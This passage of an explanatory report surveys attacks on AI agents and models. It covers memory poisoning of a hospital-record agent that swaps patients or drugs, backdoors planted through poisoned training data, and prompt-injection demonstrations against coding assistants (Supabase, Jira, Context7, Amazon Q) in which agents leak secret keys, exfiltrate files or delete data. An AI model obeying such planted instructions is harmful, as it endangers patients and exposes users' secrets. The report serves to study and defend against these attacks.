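All six errors occurred because the system searched by surname. When asked about Monica Lozano, for example, it included companies connected with Mariano Lozano and Santiago Lozano. The queries ran without any error message. The new sentence was true and helpful, and it had nothing to do with people's identities. It apparently just let the system get far enough to make a mistake that its earlier refusals had hidden.

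The size of this effect is unknown, because Amin doesn't report how many false answers the system gave before the change. The study used one main model and 20 questions that Amin wrote, only five of which were the multi-step kind that produced the errors. The system was also inconsistent. Amin asked each question three times at the model's least random setting and counted seven of the 20 for which the result differed between attempts. Four of the five multi-step questions got a false answer on some attempts but not others, so a tester who asked each question once could easily have missed the problem.

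Another system in the comparison first looked up the person's official identification number and used it to find the companies. It received the same additional sentence and made no false statements in 60 attempts. But it was worse at simple counting, passing 6 of 15 attempts, while the text-to-SQL system passed all 15.

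## Experiments on hospital-record agents with shared memory

Hospital-record agents answer clinicians' questions by querying patient databases. In these experiments, an attacker can make an agent look up the wrong patient by corrupting its memory of questions it has already answered. The attacker doesn't need to plant anything in a medical library or a database table. Looking patients up by identification number prevents mix-ups between similar names, but it doesn't help if the agent uses the wrong number.

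### How EHRAgent answers a question

The attacks below all target EHRAgent, which Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed so that clinicians could query a database of electronic health records without waiting for a data engineer.

When a question arrives, a language model reads descriptions of the tables and writes short notes on where the answer is likely to be. For a question about aspirin, for example, it notes that drugs are in the prescriptions table. The agent then searches its memory for the four past questions most like the new one and adds them to the model's context, with their notes and code. The model writes new code on the same pattern, and the agent runs it. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and a guess at the cause, then tries again, for up to ten steps.

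EHRAgent measures how similar two questions are by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. "What is the latest weight of patient 30412?" is only three changes away from the same question about patient 30977, but many more away from a question about patient 30412's blood tests. The search therefore depends more on a question's wording than on which patient it concerns.

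Shi and colleagues tested EHRAgent on public, anonymised intensive care records from two datasets. MIMIC-III covers more than 38,000 patients at one US hospital between 2001 and 2012, and eICU covers over 200,000 admissions across the United States in 2014 and 2015. Each dataset came with 580 test questions, based on what hospital staff said they wanted to ask. Using a 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent answered 59% of the MIMIC-III questions and 53% of the eICU questions correctly.

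They also measured how much the memory helped on MIMIC-III. The middle column below is the share of questions for which the code ran minus the share answered correctly, calculated from the rates they report.

| What the memory stored | Correct | Code ran, answer wrong | Code never ran properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| Every question for which the code ran | 53% | 37% | 10% |
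| Only questions answered correctly | 59% | 27% | 14% |

The best result depends on the test set's answer key, and a hospital has no such key. Without one, the agent can store everything it completes, but this raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points over having no memory, or about nine questions in 580. It also produced more wrong answers from code that ran normally. On the hardest questions, accuracy fell from 43% without a memory to 34% with one. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agent was copying its own earlier mistakes, so an unchecked memory can do damage even without an attacker.

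### One patient's question, another patient's dose

In an invented example, patient 30412 takes 2 mg of the blood thinner warfarin a day, and patient 58866 takes 7 mg. A bad entry in the agent's memory pairs a question about patient 30412's weight with notes and code that look up patient 58866 instead. When a doctor asks for patient 30412's warfarin dose, the agent retrieves this entry as an example, the model copies the switch, and the doctor reads "7 mg". If the doctor prescribes that dose, the patient gets three and a half times the right amount.

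The database is unaltered, the query only reads from it, the code runs without an error, and 7 mg is a real prescription that would be reasonable for someone else. The code contains the wrong patient number, but the doctor may see only the answer. A simple program could catch this mistake by comparing the patient number in the question with the one in the code. Swapped drugs would be harder to catch this way because a drug can have several names.

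### AgentPoison and its demands on the attacker

In the 2024 AgentPoison experiments, Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write entries directly into the agent's memory, for instance because an outside company hosted it, and could inspect the retriever's encoder to choose a trigger phrase. The attack also required this phrase to appear in the user's question. The attacker did not always need access to the exact encoder, because phrases prepared for one encoder often worked on others.

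The attack on EHRAgent aimed to delete a patient's data, not to swap two patients. EHRAgent normally starts with four stored examples, and nearly every attack the researchers tried succeeded against a memory that small. To make the test harder, they added 700 genuine entries, then planted two poisoned ones. The table shows the results for 100 test questions on two models that are now obsolete.

| Model and retriever | All retrieved examples poisoned | Deletion stated in the reasoning, once retrieved | Deletion command in the code |
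|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, DPR | 99% | 98% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, REALM | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| Llama-3-70B, DPR | 100% | 22% | 66% |
| Llama-3-70B, REALM | 97% | 8% | 69% |

The paper's summary gives an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figures. The average success rate for the final outcome was 63% across all three kinds of agent studied.

With Llama-3, the code contained the deletion command far more often than the reasoning mentioned it. With the DPR retriever, someone who read only the agent's stated reasoning would have had no warning for at least 44% of the questions. The last column measures how often the command appeared in the code, not how often data would have been lost. The tools that Shi and colleagues describe for EHRAgent don't include one for deleting records. A read-only database account would also block the command, but it wouldn't stop a swap between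 patients.

Rewording the user's question before the search considerably weakened the attack on EHRAgent. The deletion command then appeared for 17% of questions, because the reworded questions retrieved the poisoned examples much less often. The paper describes AgentPoison as resilient to this defence, which was true for the driving and question-answering agents, but it reports the EHRAgent result only in an appendix.

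### MINJA and the ordinary user

A year later, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dropped most of these assumptions. In its method, MINJA, the attacker has an ordinary account and can only ask questions and read the answers, so they can't edit the memory or change what other people ask.

The attack is possible because the agent saves its own work in a memory that all users share. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to treat one patient as another, and the agent stores the result as a past case. When a colleague later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve that case and make the same switch.

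Dong and colleagues ran EHRAgent on GPT-4 and had it store every question it processed, reasoning that users can't easily tell whether an answer is right. For each test they chose two patients in MIMIC-III or two drugs in eICU to swap. They mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones that didn't mention the attack's target, then asked 30 new questions about that target. They did this for nine pairs in each database.

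On MIMIC-III, 96% of the attack questions left a poisoned entry in the memory, and the agent followed the swap for 57% of the later questions, with a range of 43% to 77% across pairs of patients. When drugs were swapped in eICU, 99% of the attack questions left a poisoned entry, and the agent followed the swap for 90% of the later questions. As with invented package names, the baseline rate is probably close to zero.

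The success rate counts replies whose reasoning contained the swap, whether or not the agent completed the task. EHRAgent's code often fails, so the share of users who would receive the wrong patient's data may be lower than 57%.

The attack hardly affected answers to questions about other patients and drugs. Average accuracy on these questions fell by 0.7 percentage points in MIMIC-III and did not change in eICU. In individual tests, the change ranged from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 10, but each test used only 30 such questions, so this variation may be noise. A hospital that monitored the agent's overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack, because nearly all the harm falls on one patient or one drug.

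Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary questions in the mix, using three pairs from each database and the same number of attack questions.

| Ordinary questions | Swapped patients (MIMIC-III) | Swapped drugs (eICU) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 96% |
| 50 | 61% | 88% |
| 75 | 44% | 82% |
| 100 | 31% | 89% |

Additional ordinary use of the agent cut the attack's success rate by more than half for swapped patients but made little difference for swapped drugs. Dong and colleagues think this is because MIMIC-III questions are short and similar for every patient. When a question asks about a patient's weight, a genuine entry about someone else's weight can outrank a poisoned entry about the right patient's blood tests. A long drug name makes up more of the question, so it may keep the poisoned entries ranked at the top.

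In the final experiment, GPT-4o screened incoming questions. With instructions written for this particular attack, it flagged 131 of the 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III and 130 of 135 on eICU. The same instructions caught none of the attacks on a shopping agent and a quiz-answering agent, where the attack took a different form. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 123 attack questions on MIMIC-III and 121 on eICU, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III and 3 of 50 on eICU. A hospital could hardly use a filter that stops two thirds of legitimate questions. The specific filter looks much more practical for this attack, but the paper doesn't report how often it flags harmless questions, and an attacker who knew about it could change the wording.

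### Correct records about the same patient

The ordinary questions in the MINJA tests never concerned the patient under attack. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) examines what happens when the memory already holds correct entries about that patient.

The experiments used two models from 2024, one pair of patients, one question about the length of a stay in intensive care, and 50 different wordings of the attack. Before the attack, the memory was empty in the first test and held six correct entries in the others, including two about the targeted patient.

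| Correct entries at the start | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the paper also gives a rate that seems to measure how often poisoned entries reached the context. With six correct entries and three retrieved, this was 27%, so

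P(harmful output) = 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.07

where 0.25 is the implied chance that the model followed the poison once it was in the context. With an empty memory, the two factors were 1.00 and 0.62. The correct entries therefore seem to have helped in two ways, by taking places in the search results and by giving the model a good example to follow.

The test with ten retrieved entries isolates the second effect. The memory held six correct entries and the attacker had sent four messages, so the agent probably read almost the entire memory. Poisoned entries always reached the context, but the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory contained only poisoned entries.

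These numbers are rough. The 7% is rounded from 6.67%, a rate that 50 attempts can't produce but one success in 15 would. If that was the result, the true rate could be as high as about 32%. The fall from 62% is still too large to attribute to chance.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital, where the memory might hold millions of entries. Their experiment doesn't establish this. MINJA still worked for 31% of questions after 100 ordinary ones, although its attacker also asked far more attack questions than the two or four messages in Sunil and colleagues' experiment. The attack's success seems to depend on how many correct entries closely match the question, and particularly on how many concern the same patient. A patient admitted an hour ago has none, however large the memory is. Entries about other patients might still crowd out the poisoned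 ones, as they did in MIMIC-III, but they don't contain the right patient number.

### A filter that kept nothing and a filter that kept the poison

Sunil and colleagues then tried to keep poisoned entries out by running two defences together. One screens the incoming question for suspicious wording and the agent's code for dangerous commands. The other gives each finished case a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores it only if the score is high enough. It also lowers the scores of entries as they age and rechecks them before the agent uses them as examples.

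The experiments ran 101 attack questions through the system twice, with a different model each time. In each run, the same model served as both the agent and the guard.

| Model | Cases considered for storage | Rejected | Stored | Poisoned cases among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 151 | 69 | 82 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 cases, so it stored no poisoned ones. Sunil and colleagues identify only two of the 23 as attacks. They acknowledge that the defence also rejected good cases, but don't say how many. An agent with this defence would lose whatever benefit its memory provides. In tests by Shi and colleagues, memory raised accuracy by about seven percentage points when every stored case was correct, but by less than two when nobody had checked the cases. On those figures, a hospital that can't check answers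 would lose little accuracy by switching the memory off.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, two thirds of the stored cases were poisoned, and every one of them had a perfect trust score, so checking the scores again before use would have removed none. The filter probably also discarded many genuine cases. If each of the 101 attack questions produced at most one case, at most 47 of the 69 rejected cases were attacks. At least 22 were then genuine, which is at least 44% of all genuine cases.

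The conditions also favoured the defence, because the trust score depended partly on whether the agent's answer matched the known correct one, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new question. Sunil and colleagues attribute the failure to the guard rating well-phrased attacks as trustworthy. They suggest that a future version check any claim that one patient's records have moved to another against a reference database that users can't change. This seems more promising than having a model rate the claim, because the hospital already knows which numbers belong to which patients.

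### Whether a hospital would share one memory

All the MINJA results depend on a memory that one user can write to and another user's agent reads. Sunil and colleagues call this sharing necessary because one doctor or nurse's question can help the agent answer another's. Dong and colleagues present shared memory as common practice, but their examples are research systems and a consumer product rather than agents used in hospitals. The consumer example is also doubtful. They cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone" as a way for users to share saved memories, but its name suggests that it instead lets OpenAI train models on users' data.

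The EHRAgent study is weak evidence of how hospitals use such agents. Shi and colleagues tested the agent on archived records with prepared questions, so no staff shared its memory, and their main version stored only answers known to be correct. Later experiments introduced the setup that MINJA exploits, in which many users share a memory and the agent saves everything.

A hospital would have reasons to give each user a separate memory. Stored questions can contain patient numbers and medical details, so a shared memory could expose them to staff who have no part in that patient's care. Separate memories would also stop an attacker from reaching colleagues through an ordinary account. Dong and colleagues reply that the attacker could take over someone else's account, but that is harder than asking questions, and the claim that any user could carry out the attack would no longer hold. Hospital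 staff also log in under their own names, so an attacker would risk leaving a record of the questions.

Sharing memory also has practical benefits, because with separate memories each doctor's agent would have to learn the same database from scratch. A hospital could keep much of this benefit by storing the code with the patient number left blank, so that an entry shows how to find a drug dose without identifying anyone. Such an entry couldn't link one patient to another, but it could still lead the agent to read the wrong column or swap two drugs. The experiments on EHRAgent did not test this design.

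## Experiments that poison training data

An attacker can also poison a model's training data months before anyone uses the model, whereas in the earlier experiments the attacker changed something the assistant read while answering. Harm from poisoned training data depends on whether the poisoned text gets into that data, the model learns from it and retains what it learned through later training, and a user's request triggers the fault.

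### Who can do it, and who can undo it

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. The later stages, called post-training, use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and use tools.

To poison pretraining, an attacker has to publish text where model developers will collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that public discussion interfaces, such as comment sections, make this feasible because they let outsiders add text to other people's web pages. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists public repositories, changes submitted to popular projects and posts on developer forums as ways to get poisoned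 code into training data.

An attacker who plants text in potential training data can't choose when training takes place, and a developer's cleaning software may discard the text. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate whether planted text survives collection and cleaning. A poisoned page that an assistant fetches, by contrast, can work as soon as the retriever's index includes it.

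Once a model has learned a fault from poisoned training data, every company that uses the model gets the fault too. It is harder to remove than a false column comment in a database, which an administrator can delete in seconds. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't record which documents caused the fault. The developer may still have the training data, but would need to find the bad documents among many millions. A hospital that licenses the model can't search the data.

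Some researchers look for poisoning by starting from the model's output. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) tests CodeTracer, a tool for tracing malicious code suggestions, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes scanning a code generator for poisoning without access to its internals.

### False medical articles in a public training set

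Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training set. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile come from unmoderated web sources, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). Alber and colleagues replaced some of the genuine text with false medical articles written by GPT-3.5, then trained their own models, with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, on the result. A summary by NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, wrongly suggests that they poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which are much larger.

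The smallest amount of poisoned data that significantly raised the rate of harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so this was about a million tokens, or roughly 1,750 articles of average length. Generating 50,000 such articles cost the team less than $100.

People then read hundreds of passages the models had written. The prompts Alber and colleagues list are plain openings, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", although Artsi and colleagues call the prompts adversarial. No trigger phrase was necessary, so an ordinary user could have received the same answers.

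The size of the effect is less clear. Artsi and colleagues report that harmful answers increased by 4.8% at the lowest dose, but don't specify whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, a relative increase would bring the rate to about 21%, while an increase in percentage points would bring it to 24.8%. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that over 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information, but that would include errors the model makes without poisoning. It also reports that larger doses increased harmful content on medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted.

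### Why the exams missed it

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, including medical exam questions from MedQA and research questions from PubMedQA.

Several features of the tests probably explain this. The exams cover far more topics than the attack did. MedQA has 1,273 test questions, so if ten of them concerned the attacked topic and the poison made the model miss all ten, its score would fall by less than one percentage point. The exams also ask the model to choose from given answers, whereas the human reviewers found the harm in open-ended responses. PubMedQA supplies a research abstract with each question. Models this small may also have scored so poorly on hard medical questions that poisoning could not lower their scores much.

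The last explanation can't be complete, because a larger and newer model shows a similar pattern. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about the spleen and another on true ones. On a general exam of 14,042 questions, the copy trained on false statements scored 0.2 percentage points below the other. Both scored about 8 points below the original model, so the additional training lowered the score far more than the falsehoods did.

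### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a tool that checks the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of statements that each link two things by a relationship, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Their graph held 416,302 statements about 21,706 medical concepts. GPT-4 extracts statements of the same form from an answer. A program then looks for each one in the graph, allowing for synonyms, and treats it as false if there is no match.

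The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. (Artsi and colleagues give the second figure as 81.3%, which doesn't fit the published F1 score of 85.7%.)

These figures depend heavily on the mix of passages in the test. Alber and colleagues also report that the check classified 78.1% of passages correctly. If all three percentages describe the same passages, about 71% were harmful, and the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. The same calculation suggests that a version in which people apparently extracted the statements by hand wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless passages.

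In ordinary use, most answers would be harmless. If 50 of 1,000 answers were harmful, then at the automatic version's rates the check would catch 46 of them but also flag about 530 of the 950 harmless ones. The program treats a true statement that is missing from the graph the same way as a false one, so a more complete graph might reduce the false alarms. The check could send flagged answers to a second reviewer, but a clinician who had to review more than half of all answers would save little time.

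An attacker who has a copy of the finished model can alter it directly instead of poisoning its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han and colleagues (2024) implanted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested 1,025 of these facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. The attacker then has to persuade others to use the altered copy, for instance by publishing it as a free medical model.

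### From insecure suggestions to hostile commands

Most research on poisoned code models concerns backdoors, which are faults that appear only when the input contains a trigger. TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, both from 2024, trained code-completion models to suggest insecure code. TrojanPuzzle left the most suspicious part of that code out of the poisoned examples, and CodeBreaker disguised it to get past automatic checks. Both are now mainly of historical interest. *Beware What You Autocomplete* still uses them as test cases, but on CodeGen-Multi, a model several generations old.

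*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) explains that a poisoned model performs like a clean one when the trigger is absent. Ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process of building an agent. The researchers trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The attack aimed to make the agent run a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program.

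The researchers tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, and a company's name in a file path, which could turn up in a user's own request. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries, with the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Planted string |
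|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single try succeeds less often than this. If each try had the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

which gives a p of about 0.08. If some prompts worked better than others, the average chance per try would be higher. Counting 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who can wait, since an agent may meet the trigger many times and one success is enough.

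The poison caused the models to issue the command. Clean models never issued it, even with the trigger present, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The poisoned models also matched the clean ones on capability tests.

The command was the same fixed text in all three models. Hu and colleagues do not establish whether poisoning could teach an agent to add subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. Such flaws would be more like the missing path check in the experiments on poisoned example code, and harder for a monitoring program to recognise than one known command. The attack was stronger on larger models, but the largest was tiny by current standards, so the attack's success rate on a leading model is unknown.

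### Backdoors in text-to-SQL models

Work on poisoned text-to-SQL models goes back at least to *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022). TrojanSQL (2023) and ToxicSQL (2025) poisoned models so that they write a malicious query when a question contains a trigger.

The read-only account and query rewriting that Pedro and colleagues tested should still limit the damage, because they restrict a query regardless of why the model wrote it. Their second model, which inspects query results, would miss the attack because the fault lies in the model that writes the query.

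### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs can stay nearly constant as training sets grow, rather than growing in proportion. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

In one experiment, researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

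The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a model switched from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the researchers poisoned post-training data so that a model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

None of these behaviours is a medical or coding error. An invented trigger phrase appears almost nowhere outside the attacker's examples, so even a larger training set contains hardly anything that contradicts them. A false claim about a vaccine competes with true statements, which usually become more numerous as the training set grows, so the attacker might need more false articles. Alber and colleagues did not test this.

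More complex behaviours may also require more poisoned data. In a separate series of runs by Hu and colleagues, 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that produced gibberish, made the 4-billion-parameter agent issue the attacker's command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries. About 500,000 documents raised this to 20%. The comparison is imperfect because these models went through post-training and the gibberish models didn't, and each number of documents in the series was tested only once. Still, the results don't support the idea that 250 documents are enough for any behaviour. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

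*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* nevertheless extends the claim to medicine. It puts the number of samples needed to plant a backdoor in a health care system at 100 to 500, regardless of dataset size. It gives a hypothetical example in which 250 poisoned images make a hospital network's software miss early lung cancers.

### Removing what a model has learned

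More training on clean data, the obvious remedy, weakens some backdoors more than others. It slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, but made almost no difference in the agents built by Hu and colleagues. After the three stages of post-training, the file-path attack on the largest model succeeded for 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% of prompts, respectively. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose pretraining data included a few harmless poisoned examples, added to study the same question.

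Alber and colleagues tried three remedies on their poisoned medical models: an instruction to follow the best evidence, relevant PubMed abstracts in the context, and further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. However, these models had not been trained to follow instructions or make good use of retrieved text, so an assistant with that training might respond better.

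Correcting a specific falsehood works better than leaving it out of further training, although correction may not undo all the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities. Further training without the false statements didn't remove them from the models, but training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. In one experiment, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons.

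The researchers then used a game to test whether the models' decisions had also recovered. A fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cards, based on the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. The corrected models led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88.4% for clean models given the same correction. Most errors were cards other than the false capital the models had learned, so the training seems to have damaged their ability to answer this kind of question more generally.

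This result comes from three runs of one model, with false statements replacing the true ones in its training data. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Neither experiment involved medicine, but a developer who repairs a poisoned medical model could make the same mistake by checking only whether it states the correct dose, without also checking whether it uses that dose when advising on a patient.

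## Tests on products in use and recorded incidents

Apart from the tests on the Databricks and Google data agents, most of the results so far come from systems that researchers built themselves. There is less evidence about products in everyday use. Some of it comes from demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product from their own accounts, usually with invented data, and nobody loses anything. The rest comes from incidents, in which an attacker alters material or software that then reaches real users.

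Headlines often confuse tests with recorded incidents, and so do some academic papers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) introduces three "production incidents" but describes each as something that can happen, without naming a company, a date or a victim.

| Case | Kind | What the attacker altered | What followed | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
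| Supabase, 2025 | Demonstration | A message in a support ticket | A coding assistant copied secret keys into the ticket | None |
| Context7, 2026 | Demonstration | Instructions attached to a library's documentation | A coding assistant sent out secret files and deleted others | None |
| Doctronic, 2026 | Demonstration | A chat and, through it, the patient's stored notes | A note for the doctor recommended three times the usual opioid dose | None |
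| Amazon Q, 2025 | Incident | The assistant's own software | Amazon released code meant to wipe computers, but it failed to run | None |
| Cline, 2026 | Incident | The package that installs the assistant | The package also installed a second program | Unwanted software on developers' computers |

### A support ticket that exposed secret keys

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps, including many that people build alone with an AI assistant. Developers can connect these databases to a coding assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model access to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server passes the assistant's queries to the database and returns the results.

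In mid-2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated an attack on this arrangement. Tansive, which makes an open-source program for running AI agents, describes the set-up as a mock customer support desk. One table held support tickets, another held the messages in them, and a third held integration tokens, the secret keys that one program uses to log in to another.

The database used row-level security, a set of rules that determines which rows each account may see. Such rules can stop a customer from reading anyone else's tickets. But the developer's assistant, part of the code editor Cursor, connected through an account exempt from all these rules (Simon Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*).

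The attacker posted a message in a support ticket with instructions addressed to the coding assistant. When a developer later asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the assistant queried the tables, and the attacker's message entered its context. The assistant then read the table of secret keys and added its contents to the ticket as a new message, neither of which the developer had asked for. The attacker could read the keys by reopening the ticket.

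A planted advert had similarly led Pedro and colleagues' job-board chatbot to run an additional query that changed a user's email address. In the Supabase case, the attacker wanted to steal data and could collect it through the support desk. Willison calls the underlying combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Most attacks of this kind depend on a user connecting several tools that together provide all three, but Supabase's MCP server could provide them by itself.

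The first condition of the two-condition formula was easy to meet. The developer had asked for the newest tickets, so the attacker's message didn't need to outrank thousands of other entries. The demonstration shows that the model could follow the attacker's instructions, but not how often it would. General Analysis also built the support desk for the test, so the result can't show how many real companies had given an assistant the same access.

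### Supabase's account and its changes

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the company had made three changes a few weeks earlier. Its documentation now encouraged developers to give the assistant read-only access. Its software surrounded every query result with text that discouraged the model from following instructions found in the data. The company had also written automated tests to check that even weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5, resisted the attack.

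According to the engineer, the published attacks stopped working after these changes. If so, up-to-date installations were already partly protected when the demonstration spread in early July. He still called the changes mitigations and described prompt injection as generally unsolved. He also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting flaws or answered the company's messages.

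In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase was more open about what had gone wrong. It conceded that the warnings, together with experiments using a second model to spot dangerous content, had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice became never to connect an AI agent to production data, the live records of real customers. It advised developers to use a test database or anonymised data instead, and to keep the setting that asks them to approve each action, although it expects people to grow tired of approving.

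The company said it was working on further measures, including access keys with narrower permissions and a mode that locks down risky functions when real customer data is involved.

Supabase also said it knew of no reported case in which a customer had lost data this way, and it denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it described as fully enforced. That denial is true only in a narrow sense. The database applied its rules to every account subject to them, but the assistant was using an exempt account, so a customer's keys could still end up in a stranger's ticket.

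Read-only access would have blocked the last step of the demonstration, because the assistant could not have written to the ticket. The company still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, since the assistant can read private rows and repeat them in its answer. If the developer has also connected a tool that sends messages or opens web addresses, the attacker may again be able to get the data out.

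Like database permissions, these measures wouldn't stop a doctored definition of revenue. The advice to avoid production data also suits a programmer building an app better than an analyst who needs last quarter's actual sales. A data agent could sometimes work from a copy without customers' names, but the copy would contain the same false definition.

### Tickets and files that reached other assistants

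A month after the Supabase case, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack that reached Cursor through more steps. Willison (2025) explains in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that companies often link Zendesk, which handles customer support emails, to Jira, which programmers use to track work. An outside email can then automatically become a Jira ticket. In the demonstration, a ticket contained disguised instructions for Cursor to look for a secret key in the project's code and send it to an outside web address.

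Anyone who could email customer support could write to the coding assistant's knowledge source, even without an account on any of the company's systems.

Instructions can also be invisible to the developer. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published the security notice *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* in October 2025 in response to attacks that the security blog Embrace The Red had demonstrated on two of its coding products. AWS pointed out that the attacks needed an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file. But the assistant could run the commands without asking the user to confirm them, and in some cases invisible characters concealed the instructions. Programmers routinely open unfamiliar files, so AWS's conditions exclude little ordinary work.

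### Instructions attached to documentation

Upstash's Context7 service gives coding assistants current documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that developers had downloaded the Context7 server more than 8 million times. Each library's maintainers could add rules for how an assistant should interpret the documentation, and Context7 delivered these rules exactly as written.

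In a test in early 2026, researchers at Noma Labs put malicious rules in a library entry and had a coding assistant look it up. Following the rules, the assistant searched the developer's computer for files that hold passwords and keys and sent their contents to a repository the researchers controlled. It then deleted local files as a supposed cleanup step.

The attackers in *ImportSnare* had to make their poisoned documents rank above genuine ones. On Context7, the rules came with the documentation whenever an assistant looked up that library, so the chance of delivery depended on how many developers asked about it. Few would presumably ask about a new library from an unknown author, but Noma Labs warned that attackers can manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores to make a library look credible. An attacker who took over the account of a popular library's maintainer could reach the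 developers who already use it.

Noma Labs reported the flaw on 18 February. Upstash began work the next day, and on 23 February it released a fix that cleans the rules before delivery and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. The fix deals with planted instructions, so it may not catch documentation that merely recommends the wrong package.

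Infosecurity Magazine calls the Context7 flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. The scoring system separates damage to the flawed product from damage to connected systems. VulnCheck found no damage to Context7 itself but high potential damage to connected systems, which probably explains the medium score. Developers who use such scores to decide what to fix first could underestimate flaws in services that supply information to an assistant, because most of the harm occurs on other people's computers.

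The US government's database of software flaws (NVD) also has an entry, *CVE-2026-75130*, which covers versions up to 2.1.2. Both entries document a weakness in the product without identifying a victim.

### False bulletins and a stored medical note

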